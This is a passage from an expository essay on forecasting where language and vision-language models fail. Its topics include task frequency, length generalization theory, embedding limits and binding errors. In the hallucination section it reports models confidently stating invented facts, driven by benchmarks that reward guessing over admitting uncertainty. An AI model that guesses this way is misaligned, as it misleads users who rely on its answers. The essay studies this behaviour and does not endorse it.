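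OpenAI hid o1-preview's chain of thought but reported its length in tokens. The model scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. It also used more tokens on rot-12 than on rot-13. Users who looked only at the answers would have missed this difference in difficulty, though they would still have had longer waits and higher costs. In the other three tasks, the common and rare versions took almost the same number of tokens.

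McCoy and colleagues consider both the improvement and the remaining gaps consistent with their approach, since o1 had reasoning training and probably a great deal of next-word training. That is plausible, but anyone who names two opposing influences without estimating their strengths can explain almost any mixture of success and failure. Answer probability still affects o1, which is better evidence for their approach because reasoning training could have removed that effect.

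No one appears to have rerun these experiments on the frontier models of 2025 or 2026. The percentages for GPT-4 and o1-preview are therefore of very little use to someone using a current model, and we don't know whether the order of difficulty is still the same. Researchers have studied related effects in newer models that anyone can download, but those are not frontier models.

*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) rebuilds a benchmark of 67 kinds of English grammar test using common, rare and very rare words. Each item is a pair of sentences, only one of which is acceptable, and a model passes if it gives that one the higher probability. Every pretrained model gave lower probabilities to sentences with rarer words, but replacing common words with very rare ones lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. Greater size did not prevent this loss, which was largest for the larger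 of two Gemma 4 models, with 31 billion parameters.

The losses were concentrated where the answer depends on knowing a particular word. "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" is acceptable, but the same sentence with "lolled" is not, because "loll" doesn't take an object. Performance on agreement, as in "these dealerships", hardly dropped. This fits the contrast between ciphers and birthdays, where unfamiliar inputs do the most harm when the model needs to have learned something about the specific item.

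Language models can also favor a common meaning when they have little evidence, as in the cipher example. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (Başar, Matusevych and colleagues, 2026) examined "may", which can express possibility or permission. In American English corpora, it expresses possibility 83% of the time. A method that compared the internal vectors of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model for isolated sentences identified 99% of the cases of possibility but only 27% of the cases of permission. On another set of sentences, whose context made the meaning clear, it identified at least 90% of both. RoBERTa, which also reads the words that follow "may", had no such bias on the isolated sentences. These are small, older models, and a bias in internal vectors need not appear in written answers.

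Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) ran a smaller experiment in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*. They trained a model on 100 million words and tested it throughout training on the original version of the grammar tests. In 24 of the 67 categories, the model favoured the unacceptable sentences early in training and still did at the end. Common word pairs account for some of these errors. In one category, the unacceptable sentences contain frequent pairs such as "What is", while the acceptable ones have a noun after "What". In other categories, the test sentences were odd or ambiguous, so the count of 24 overstates how much grammar the model had got wrong.

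### Why models state falsehoods with confidence

The birthday task showed that models do worse on people whose names are less common. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive how often a pretrained model should get facts like birthdays wrong. They also try to explain why it hallucinates, meaning that it gives a false answer instead of admitting ignorance. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

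Their proof connects writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are plausible errors. The model can serve as a judge if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that

share of errors when writing ≥ 2 × share of errors when judging − corrections

One correction is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a birthday, where 364 dates are wrong. The other is small when the model is calibrated, which roughly means that its probabilities match how often things occur in the text. Pretraining encourages calibration, because if the probabilities were too high or too low overall, rescaling them would make the model better at predicting the text.

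No pattern connects people's names with their birthdays, so a model has to guess any date that its training text never gave. To estimate how often this will happen, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of observations that occur exactly once is an estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in a text are about people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of further birthday questions of the same kind will be about people whose birthday does not appear at all. A calibrated model gives dates about as readily as its training text does, so it should be wrong on at least about 20% of these questions. The model may remember the birthdays that appear once, since the method uses them only to estimate how many are missing.

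The exact result includes an allowance for chance. With N statements, a share s of facts seen once, and δ for any lack of calibration, the error rate for birthdays is, with a probability of at least 99%, no lower than

s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For s = 20%, perfect calibration and 100 million statements, the bound is about 18%. For 10,000 statements it is negative, so it is useless. Kalai and Vempala had already proved a simpler bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), but it did not allow for questions or for the answer "I don't know".

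The result applies to models straight after pretraining. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would imitate its training text poorly. Post-training can teach a model to decline more often, but this has only partly worked, and Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the usual tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

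They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, and deducting 9 points for a mistake. A model that is 80% sure would then lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), while one that is 95% sure would gain half a point (0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5). In general, the deduction for a confidence threshold t is t/(1 − t).

This explains why a developer who wants high scores would produce a model that guesses, but it does not measure how much of the guessing comes from such scores. Finished models differ widely in how often they guess. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test in which 57 models had to classify 200 invented species and could answer "NA" for unknown ones. The share of false answers ranged from 0.5% to 92%, and a forecaster who knew only that a model had learned from text could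 not have predicted its share. GPT-5 correctly declined 97.5% of the time. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. GPT-5 may do worse on real people whom its training text barely mentions, since invented species are only one kind of unknown.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the account published in *Nature* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), traces the original errors to next-word pretraining. According to the paper, errors are unavoidable on one-off details but avoidable on recurring regularities such as grammar. This agrees with the small losses that White and Arase found for rare words. But the 2025 proof would apply to any model fitted to the same distribution of text, whether or not it predicts one word at a time. It therefore supports predicting failures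 from the training data and the goal of matching them more than from next-word training in particular.

### Is it only that rare things are harder?

The effect of task frequency was largely predictable without analysing next-word prediction, because every learner does worse on things it has seldom practised. Anyone might have guessed that a common cipher would be easier than a rare one. The analysis mainly added a way to measure what is common. This measure is approximate, since McCoy and colleagues had to use public text collections in place of the GPT models' training data.

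The objection is weaker against the results on answer probability, since unusual questions caused little trouble on most of the tasks. The errors also tended towards familiar text, as when GPT-4 "decoded" a rot-10 message about a doctor of humanities as Hamlet's "To be or not to be". The rule that rare things are harder doesn't predict this pattern, because lack of practice could just as well produce garbled letters. The Bayesian analysis implies such errors when the likelihoods carry almost no information and only the prior is left. A fluent and plausible decoding is therefore no sign that the model got it right.

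A failure on a task that a model has practised thousands of times would answer the objection more directly. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) produced one in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, using a map of numbered points in which several separate paths lead out from a central start. The model gets the list of connections in random order, along with the start and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write out the route. For example, one path might run 5, 31, 3, 77 and another 5, 12, 40, 8. If the goal is 77, the answer is 5, 31, 3, 77. The route is easy to find by working backwards from 77, because only one connection leads into each point.

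Next-word training makes this method hard to learn. At each step, the model receives the correct answer so far and is trained to predict the next point. Once it has received 31, it can find 3 by looking up the connection that starts at 31, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. The shortcut works for every step except the first, where the model has to choose between 31 and 12.

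By then, training on the later steps no longer helps the model learn to work backwards. Only the first step still requires that method, and a partly correct version of it produces a more or less arbitrary first step, so training gets no signal that the model is getting closer. Under Bachmann and Nagarajan's assumptions, the time needed to learn the first step without help from the later ones grows exponentially with the length of the path.

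The researchers trained several small models, including transformers and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on 200,000 examples. The models learned the training examples perfectly but did no better than chance on new maps of the same shape, finding the route about half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. When given a wrong first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, as expected if they had learned the shortcut.

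Changing the training task made a large difference. Models that learned to write the route backwards, starting from the goal, could solve the problem. In another version, the models could not see the earlier steps of the correct answer during training, which made the shortcut impossible. Most maps were then too hard to learn, but the models learned some of the easier ones and also solved new examples of them. So the networks were capable of the task, but the usual training method prevented them from learning it.

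Neither rarity nor distribution shift explains the failure, since the new maps came from the same distribution as the training maps. Bachmann and Nagarajan contrast this failure with the idea that performance on such tasks depends on how often the tasks appear in pretraining. They also distinguish it from the better-known argument that small errors accumulate over a long answer, because here the model goes wrong at the first step.

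Their evidence comes from one artificial task and an additional arithmetic experiment, and the largest transformer they used was a version of GPT-2. They suggest that models may have similar trouble with stories in which a writer must settle the backstory before describing the conflict, but have not tested this. A chain of thought could also avoid the problem, because a model that wrote out the backward route before answering would be doing the reversed task, which the trained models could solve. The prediction therefore applies mainly when a model must write an early word that depends on a later one and cannot work out the later one first.

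## Does the architecture predict where they fail?

Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks were capable of finding the route but did not learn to do so with ordinary training. If a failure comes from the architecture instead, no change in the training will remove it, and somebody may be able to prove in advance that it will happen.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert produced the most famous proofs of this kind in *Perceptrons* (1969). They studied a network in which many units each receive input from part of an image and send signals to one output unit. The output unit multiplies each signal by an adjustable weight, adds the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Minsky and Papert proved that such a network cannot compute parity (whether the number of active points in the image is odd or even) unless at least one unit receives input from the whole image.

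The smallest case needs only a few lines. Suppose the output unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should fire when exactly one of them is 1. Its weights w₁ and w₂ and its threshold θ have to satisfy

0 ≤ θ, w₁ > θ, w₂ > θ, w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last condition. No weights meet all the conditions, so training can't help.

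These proofs are correct for networks with one layer of adjustable weights. With another layer, one unit can detect that at least one input is 1, another can detect that both are, and the output unit can fire when only the "at least one" unit is active. Many readers thought the book had shown the limits of neural networks in general. Minsky and Papert encouraged this by writing that they expected the extension to more layers to be sterile, but by 1986 researchers were training multilayer networks to compute parity. Arguments of this kind, including later ones about whether networks can recombine familiar parts systematically, apply only to the kind of network they define.

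### Tasks that carry over to longer inputs

Transformers also have trouble with parity, mainly on inputs longer than those they trained on. Success on such inputs is called length generalization. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents a theory of which tasks allow it.

They describe tasks in an extended version of C-RASP, a very restricted programming language. At each position in a string, a C-RASP program can check which symbol is there and count how many positions so far have some property. It can add, subtract and compare counts, and combine yes-or-no results with "and" and "not". The extended version can also look back a fixed distance and check where a position falls in a repeating cycle, for example whether it is odd or even. But it can't calculate an arbitrary position and go straight to it.

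A program can tell whether a string has more a's than b's by counting both. It can also tell whether a string of only a's has an even length by checking whether the last position is even. But no program can tell whether a string that mixes a's and b's contains an even number of a's. The b's also take up positions, so the last position no longer gives the number of a's, and the language has no operation for the remainder after dividing a count by two. A program could list the acceptable counts (0, 2, 4 and so on), but a long enough string can contain more a's than any finite list covers.

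To connect these programs with transformers, Huang and colleagues define an imaginary "limit transformer". It has a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision but accepts inputs of any length. It can use position only in the ways that C-RASP allows. Every C-RASP program has a matching limit transformer.

Suppose some limit transformer does a task correctly at every length. For each n, consider the ordinary transformers that have room for n symbols and give the right answer on every input up to length n/2, and pick one that is as simple as possible, or very nearly. By the theorem, once n is large enough, this transformer will also be right on all inputs up to length n.

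The proof works by elimination. The preference for simplicity leaves only finitely many algorithms that the chosen transformers could be carrying out. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake on some input and is ruled out once the training inputs are long enough to include it, so eventually only correct algorithms remain. When no limit transformer can do the task, the chosen transformers can't settle on a single algorithm and must become more complex in some way as the inputs get longer.

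The theorem assumes that the model fits every short input perfectly, but developers train on only a sample of them. It also assumes a search for the simplest solution, while real training adjusts the parameters step by step and may reach a different one. It doesn't establish how long the training inputs have to be. It covers transformers that learn a separate signal for each position or have no position signals, but many current models use other schemes. It guarantees success on some tasks but doesn't rule out success at double the training length on the others, so the predictions of failure rest largely on experiments.

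### Why repeated symbols make copying hard

Copying a string shows the difference between the two kinds of task. Suppose a model has to copy "K 7 Q 3" and has written "K 7" so far. It can find the next symbol by looking up 7 in the original and taking the symbol after it. Transformers can do this in two steps. In one layer, each position stores the symbol just before it. In a later layer, an attention operation called an induction head finds the position that stored a 7 and copies the symbol at that position, which is Q.

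If the string is "K 7 Q 7 3", the lookup is ambiguous, because both Q and 3 come after a 7. Matching two symbols at a time would solve this example, since only 3 follows "Q 7", but in longer strings the pairs repeat too. Counting the symbols copied so far would always work, but the model would have to read the symbol at the corresponding position in the original. The distance to that position depends on the string's length, and C-RASP allows only fixed distances.

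Huang and colleagues prove that the limit transformers in their theorem can't copy arbitrary strings. In their proof, Alice has the first half of a text with 2N symbols and Bob has the second half. Alice can tell Bob everything he needs to work out the transformer's activity in his half with a message of only C log N bits, where C doesn't depend on N. But if Bob's half should be a copy of N arbitrary zeros and ones, he needs N bits. When N goes from a thousand to a million, the message only doubles in length, while the information needed grows a thousandfold. The argument doesn't apply to strings without repeats, which can't be longer than the alphabet. A similar argument shows that these limit transformers can't add numbers of arbitrary length.

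### How well the theory predicts

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. The results on eight algorithmic tasks agreed with the theory. For example, the transformers succeeded at copying strings without repeated symbols but had difficulty when symbols repeated. Huang and colleagues also tested them on 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise in one pass. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of these languages and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalised on the 13 and failed on the other four.

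One task the transformers failed was recognising strings in which the last symbol other than e is b, which a person can do at a glance. LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory, do well on all 17 languages. This is good evidence that the transformers' failures come from their architecture, since the tasks are not hard in themselves.

Researchers already knew about several of these successes and failures, so the theory was partly an explanation of old results. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure that decides whether C-RASP can express any given regular language, so nobody has to search for a program by hand. This allowed a larger test on 125 languages, many randomly generated, with models trained on strings of up to 50 symbols. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect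 well beyond that length for the languages in C-RASP, but soon collapsed for the others as strings got longer.

The procedure can separate languages that look equally easy. One language consists of strings built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa", and another of strings built from "ab" and "aabb". Models' accuracy on longer strings differed sharply between the two, and no earlier theory explained why. But Yang and colleagues used models without position signals, and for each language their main chart shows the best of the training runs that learned the short strings perfectly. The chart is therefore better evidence of what such models can learn than of what a single training run will produce.

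A different result seems to contradict the theory. For any fixed limit, C-RASP can express parity for strings with no more a's than the limit. With a limit of 50, a program only has to list the 26 even counts from 0 to 50. The theory therefore predicts that transformers will generalise to longer strings of this kind, but in experiments they don't. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the number of training examples needed (*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, 2026). They prove that, for two fragments of C-RASP, the number of examples needed grows at most exponentially with the length of the shortest program.

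The list for parity grows in proportion to the limit, so the number of examples that suffices grows exponentially with the limit. Checking whether a string has more than 50 a's takes a single comparison, and a larger limit only adds digits to the program, so the number of examples that suffices for this task grows much more slowly. In Zetzsche and colleagues' experiments, models trained on the counting task were at least 93.8% accurate on strings up to three times the training length, for every limit from 2 to 64.

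This makes the prediction more useful, because program length gives a scale of difficulty, while the original theory gave only a yes or no. But the proof gives a number of examples that is enough, and Zetzsche and colleagues acknowledge that fewer might do. The proof therefore explains how the theory could be right even though bounded parity fails, but it doesn't show that bounded parity had to fail.

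Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, is more sceptical of blaming the architecture and argues that failures on complex reasoning typically come from training data with too few hard or intermediate examples. He trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and asked them questions that combine two facts, such as when Bob was born, given Ann's year of birth and the fact that Bob was born in the same year. Models of every architecture he tried could only guess. He also avoids comparing architectures by length generalization because it often varies with the random starting values and the order of the training examples.

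His own results show that small changes in architecture can still matter a lot. Adding layers that mix each token's vector with those of its close neighbours at least doubled the number of links that transformers could follow in a chain of references without writing out steps. It also made models without position signals perform as well as models with a standard kind of position signal. So knowing only that a system is a transformer isn't enough to predict how far it can follow such a chain.

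### Do the limits survive pretraining?

Commercial language models are much larger than the networks in these experiments and learn from far more text. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same limits apply to these larger models. They gave strings of 10 to 50 letters and digits to two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen 2.5 models, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters.

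In the retrieval tasks, the model had to name the symbol to the right or left of a given one. If the given symbol occurred more than once, the task specified its first or last occurrence. In the copying tasks, the model had to reproduce the string forwards or backwards. C-RASP can express retrieval from the first occurrence but not from the last, whether the symbol to be named is on the right or the left. The researchers also trained an older model, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, on the individual tasks with strings of up to 100 symbols and tested it on strings of 101 to 200.

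| Task | Prediction for longer strings | Four pretrained models, 10 to 50 symbols | GPT-2 after training on the task, 101 to 200 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve next to a symbol that occurs once | Success | Fairly good to the right, worse to the left | Perfect |
| Retrieve next to the first occurrence | Success | Poor | Perfect |
| Retrieve next to the last occurrence | Failure | Poor | Less accurate |
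| Copy without repeats | Success | Nearly perfect forwards, worse backwards | Perfect |
| Copy with repeats | Failure | Nearly perfect forwards, worse backwards | Less accurate |

The theory poorly predicted how the pretrained models would perform on short strings. The models did badly on retrieval from the first occurrence, which the theory classes as learnable, and nearly perfectly on forward copying with repeats, which it classes as a problem. The copying result doesn't refute the theory, because 50 symbols is short compared with the texts these models trained on. The failure on first occurrences is harder to reconcile with forecasting from architecture alone.

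All four models were better at finding what comes next than what came before, for every prompt and length. Veitsman and colleagues suggest that ordinary text gives a model more practice at the first task. They found attention heads that do the leftward lookup, and removing these heads ruined backward copying but hardly affected forward copying. Removing induction heads had the opposite effect. Training on backward copying strengthened the leftward heads and largely removed the difference between directions, which came from the training data.

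More training did not fix the failures on tasks outside C-RASP. The theory correctly predicted which tasks GPT-2 could learn to do at greater lengths and which it couldn't. That forecast can help a developer decide whether further training is worth the cost. However, the evidence comes from one fairly small model that is old by current standards.

The researchers tested whether the copying problem returns in longer texts by having the larger models copy meaningless Latin-style paragraphs of about 500 tokens. In copies of roughly the right length, where a user would be least likely to notice a mistake, almost all errors began at tokens that appear more than once in the paragraph with different tokens after them. The theory predicted that errors would start at these ambiguous tokens, but not which of them would cause one. Some errors grew into long invented passages. The same models copied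 passages from recent scientific papers perfectly, probably because the meaning helped them choose the right continuation.

The difference between directions also appeared in an ordinary programming task. Given a list of recent changes to a project, each identified by a string of letters and digits, the Llama models repeated the list almost perfectly but made more mistakes when reversing it. The Qwen models couldn't do the task at all.

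### Too few dimensions, and letters inside tokens

Search systems have a limit that is easier to prove. Many represent each document and query as an embedding, a list of d numbers. To score a document, the system multiplies each number in the document's embedding by the corresponding number in the query's and adds the products. It then returns the documents with the highest scores.

If d = 1, each document is a single number. A positive query number ranks the documents from highest to lowest, and a negative one reverses the order. With three documents, the middle one can never come first, so the system will fail on any query for which it is the only right answer. More generally, for any d + 2 documents in d dimensions, there is at least one group that no query can rank above all the others. Better training can change which groups these are, but removing them requires a larger d.

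*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) expresses the requirement in terms of the rank of a table of scores, with a row for each query and a column for each document. Rank is the number of independent patterns needed to build all the rows, and with d-dimensional embeddings it can't exceed d. The smallest dimension that works is therefore the lowest rank of any table in which every query's relevant documents score higher than its irrelevant ones.

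How restrictive this is depends on which combinations of documents users want, so a forecaster has to know those as well as the dimension. If users want every combination of k documents, the dimension needed depends only on k, not on the size of the collection, provided the system can distinguish arbitrarily small differences in score. Real systems store numbers with limited precision, so they need some margin between scores, which can require more dimensions.

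Language models often miscount the letters in a word. The usual explanation is that they process tokens rather than letters, which makes this a popular example of a failure caused by design. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) shows that this explanation is incomplete, because letter counts can still be worked out from tokens. If a tokeniser splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", the number of r's is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. The vocabulary is finite, so a model could in principle store how many times each letter occurs in each token and add up the numbers.

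The model still has to learn each token's spelling from text, and then count correctly. Boman cites a study by Fu and colleagues in which errors were more closely associated with the length of the word, the number of tokens and repeats of the letter than with the frequency of the word or its tokens. This suggests that counting itself is part of the problem. McCoy and colleagues, by contrast, found that the frequency of a task or answer made a large difference.

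Boman proposes tests that could separate these causes. One is to give a model the same word split into tokens in different ways. Another is to insert a correct or slightly wrong spelling before the model answers and see whether the count changes. He has not yet reported results, so it is unclear how many of the errors come from tokens.

### What chains of thought and tools change

When a transformer answers immediately, it passes its input through the same number of layers however long the input is. This confines it to a class of problems called TC⁰, roughly those that a fixed number of parallel steps can solve at any input length. Parity is in this class, so a transformer can compute it in principle. Most researchers believe that some other problems, such as keeping track of five objects through a long series of rearrangements, are outside it.

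With a chain of thought, the model runs again for every token it writes, and each run can use the earlier tokens. Several researchers have proved that this removes the limit in principle, because a transformer with a long enough chain of thought can carry out any computation. These proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but not whether training would find them.

In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) applied the theory of length generalization to chains of thought. They proved that if a chain uses a fixed set of symbols and C-RASP can express every step, the problem must be in TC⁰. For problems outside TC⁰, training on short chains is therefore not guaranteed to carry over to longer ones. This is because a long calculation requires a model to copy parts of its chain and find the latest value of a variable,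 and C-RASP handles both badly.

The format of the notes can help. One remedy is to give each item a unique label, which Kraus and colleagues call a signpost, so that a lookup has only one match. Another is to record changes instead of values. Suppose a variable starts at 0 and its recorded changes are "0 to 1", "1 to 0" and "0 to 1". The variable has changed to 1 twice and away from 1 once, so its value is now 1. The model can work this out by comparing the two counts, without identifying the latest entry. Kraus and colleagues proved that, with unlimited signposts and changes recorded this way, C-RASP's successor for unlimited alphabets can express any computation.

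Transformers can learn parity if they write suitable notes. For the string 1101, the model writes "even, odd, even, odd", alternating until it has written one more word than there are 1s. The last word is the answer. Each step only requires comparing two counts and checking the previous word. Kraus and colleagues trained small transformers with this format on strings of up to 30 symbols, and they also worked well on strings of up to 60. Transformers trained with an ordinary chain of thought did not. On the rearrangement problem, signposts helped up to about 1.7 times the training length, and also recording changes improved the results further.

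The researchers also tried both remedies on three larger models without any extra training. Using numbers as signposts generally improved the models' reasoning on longer problems. When the models had to give the final value of a variable in a program without showing any steps, they did much better if comments in the code listed each old and new value. None of the three was a reasoning model. Reinforcement learning might lead a reasoning model to discover such formats by itself, but these experiments didn't test that. A forecaster who knows only that a model can reason step by step can't tell whether its notes have a form that works on longer problems.

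A model can avoid some limits completely by using tools. A short program can compute parity, count letters or find the last occurrence of a symbol without error, however long the input. Veitsman and colleagues suggest that developers use a programmatic copy-and-paste tool for long strings without meaning, such as DNA sequences, though they haven't tested this.

Whether such a tool helps depends on how it receives its input. If the model can have the program read a file, the program gets the exact text. If the model has to type a long DNA sequence into the program, it must copy the sequence token by token, and the program will process any copying mistakes as part of the input. To predict errors in a system with tools, a forecaster needs to know which text reaches each tool directly and which the model has to retype.

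## Do the limits of human minds predict the limits of models?

Psychologists know many situations in which people reliably make mistakes, and can often explain why. If a model's design has the same weakness, their findings could show where to look for failures before anyone tests the model. Researchers have tried this with two human limits: people mix up the objects in a scene they only glimpse, and they do worse on some tasks when they think them through in words.

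### How people come to see a red square that isn't there

Someone who sees a green square and a red circle for a fraction of a second may report a red square. The viewer has registered the right colours and shapes but combined them wrongly, an error psychologists call an illusory conjunction. The binding problem is the problem of working out which features belong to the same object.

The problem comes from an efficient way of representing things. To recognise every combination of 8 colours and 8 shapes, a system could use a conjunctive code, with a separate detector for each of the 64 combinations, or a compositional code, with 8 colour detectors and 8 shape detectors. The compositional code needs only 16 detectors, and whatever the system learns about red things also applies to a red triangle, even if it has never seen one. But a green square with a red circle activates the same four detectors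 as a red square with a green circle.

People avoid the confusion by attending to one object at a time, which takes longer. When they look for a green L among red Ls and green Ts, the search takes longer the more letters there are. A green circle among red circles stands out at once, no matter how many there are, because its colour is enough to identify it.

A vision language model accepts images as well as text. Typically, an image network turns patches of the picture into vectors, and a language model processes these along with the words. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) proposed that such models can't keep track of which features belong to which object because they lack anything like serial attention. If so, the models should make the same mistakes that people make when they have to answer quickly.

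### Old failures and a new prediction

Campbell and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on both kinds of search with 4 to 50 distractors. All four were perfect when the target had a unique colour, regardless of the number of distractors, so crowded images were not a problem in themselves. When the target shared its colour with some distractors and its shape with the rest, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number of objects increased.

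The models counted up to about five objects reliably, but their accuracy dropped sharply starting at six. People have a similar limit, between four and six, when they judge a number at a glance. Four image generators also had trouble drawing six or more animals or food items.

Other researchers had already reported that these models count badly, so the binding problem explained a known failure. The explanation doesn't fit the counting results perfectly. The models did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to similar objects having more overlap in their representations. But swapping features between identical objects changes nothing, so the models would have to be losing track of which objects they had already counted. The prompt also told the models to describe each object before giving the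 total, and a written list is easier to follow when every entry is different.

The theory's new prediction was that, if binding is the difficulty, errors should increase with the number of feature triplets as well as with the number of objects. A feature triplet is a set of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one. In a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, for example, the first two share a colour and the last two share a shape, so a system that mixes up their features might report a yellow X. Errors increased as predicted, both when models described pictures and when image generators drew scenes from a description.

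Nobody would expect this effect just from knowing that crowded pictures are hard. However, the researchers varied the number of triplets by using more or fewer colours and shapes, so part of the effect may come from the objects looking more alike in general. They also measured errors by the number of changes needed to correct the model's description. This counts missing objects as well as invented ones, so it doesn't show how many of the extra errors were illusory conjunctions.

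Campbell and colleagues also tested whether separating the objects would help. The models had to choose which of two pairs of shapes had the same relations as a third pair, such as the same shape but different colours. GPT-4v solved 91% of these problems when all three pairs were in one image and 99% when each pair was in a separate image. Gemini Ultra 1.5 improved only from 56% to 60%, so it must have had some other difficulty too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes either way.

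### Looking for the cause inside the models

A model can make the same mistakes as a person for different reasons, so later studies examined the internal vectors of open-weight models.

One possibility was that the image network loses the information about which features go together before the language model receives anything. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the image network DINOv2. Each picture contained 18 of the 36 objects that can be made from six colours and six shapes. Knowing only which colours and shapes were present would still leave about 8 billion possible sets of objects. The researchers trained small networks to identify the objects from DINOv2's vectors. The single vector that summarises the image held less than half of the information about which objects were present, but the vectors for the separate patches together held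 about 92%.

Vision language models usually receive the patch vectors, so a lack of information is probably not the main reason for their errors. The study can't confirm this, because a specially trained network may extract information that a language model never uses.

Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, found the overlap that the theory predicts in Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model. Objects that shared only a colour or only a shape had partly similar vectors. The overall pattern of similarities correlated more strongly with an ideal compositional code (0.93) than with an ideal conjunctive one (0.63). When the model searched for a target, it attended more to distractors that shared one of the target's features than to those that shared neither.

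In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) showed how this kind of overlap can lead to a wrong answer. They asked an earlier model in the same family to name the one object missing from a description. The model first worked out the object's position, then used the position to look up its colour and shape. Its internal signal for the position was weaker when the objects shared many features. With 16 objects, its accuracy fell from 79% when they shared few features to 59% when they shared many.

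The researchers then replaced the weak signal with an average of the signals from the easier pictures, and accuracy rose from 59% to 70%. This intervention shows that the weak signal causes a good part of the errors, which a correlation could not have shown. The researchers don't know why shared features weaken the signal.

### Training a model to point

If people solve the binding problem by attending to objects in turn, a model that does the same should make fewer errors. The developers of Molmo, another open model, trained it to point by writing the coordinates of each object before it answers. Haputhanthri and colleagues found that Molmo's attention moved from object to object as it wrote, although it had been trained only on what to write, not where to attend. They showed that the attention controlled the pointing by replacing the attention pattern for one object with that for a later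 one, after which Molmo continued from the later object and skipped those in between.

They then trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL. One answered directly, while the other first pointed at the objects and described them one by one. In the search task, the training pictures contained at most one target among 50 objects, and both versions became nearly perfect at finding a single target. Pictures with several targets should be easier, but only the pointing version still did well on them. In the counting task, the researchers trained both versions on up to 10 objects and tested them on 11 to 15. The pointing version still counted well, while the direct version's accuracy fell to 0%. The direct version had apparently learned a shortcut that worked only on pictures like its training pictures.

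Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that pointing eliminates binding errors, but their evidence comes from simple coloured shapes. Pointing also helped the model count objects in photographs, but the model struggled with or without it, even with numbers that had appeared in training. The method also requires training examples with the coordinates of every object, which would be impractical to produce for every kind of visual task.

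The failure of the direct version fits a forecast Campbell and colleagues made in 2024. They relied on a theory by Steven Frankland, Taylor Webb and Jonathan Cohen, who argue that reusable representations help a system generalise but interfere with each other when the system uses them for several things at once. A system can avoid this interference by handling one thing at a time, or by giving each combination its own representation and losing the benefits of reuse. Campbell and colleagues therefore expected extra training on crowded pictures to reduce binding errors only by making the model generalise worse.

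Three researchers worked on both papers, and the later paper didn't check whether the direct version had given up its compositional code. The forecast was still unusually good, because it came before the experiment and the 2024 paper had also identified serial processing as the change most likely to remove the failure while keeping a compositional code.

A chain of thought is serial too, but it doesn't necessarily make a model examine one part of the picture at a time. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, drew three horizontal lines across each picture and told the models to scan it row by row. GPT-4o's accuracy at counting 10 to 20 flat shapes rose from 12% to 39%, but its counting accuracy on natural images rose only from 30% to 36%. Text instructions without the lines were not enough, and asking for a chain of thought sometimes made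 the results worse.

### Forecasting from human reaction times

Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) tried to turn the theory into a general forecasting method in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*. If people need many steps for a visual task, they should take longer to do it, and models without serial attention should get it wrong more often. A forecaster could then time people on a new task before trying it on any model.

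In one experiment, people and models looked for the odd one out among six geometric figures. Across 37 geometric concepts, the models tended to be less accurate on those that took people longer (a correlation of −0.73) and on those where people made more mistakes (a correlation of 0.75 between the two accuracies). Because the models' accuracy tracked both, reaction time may have measured little more than general difficulty.

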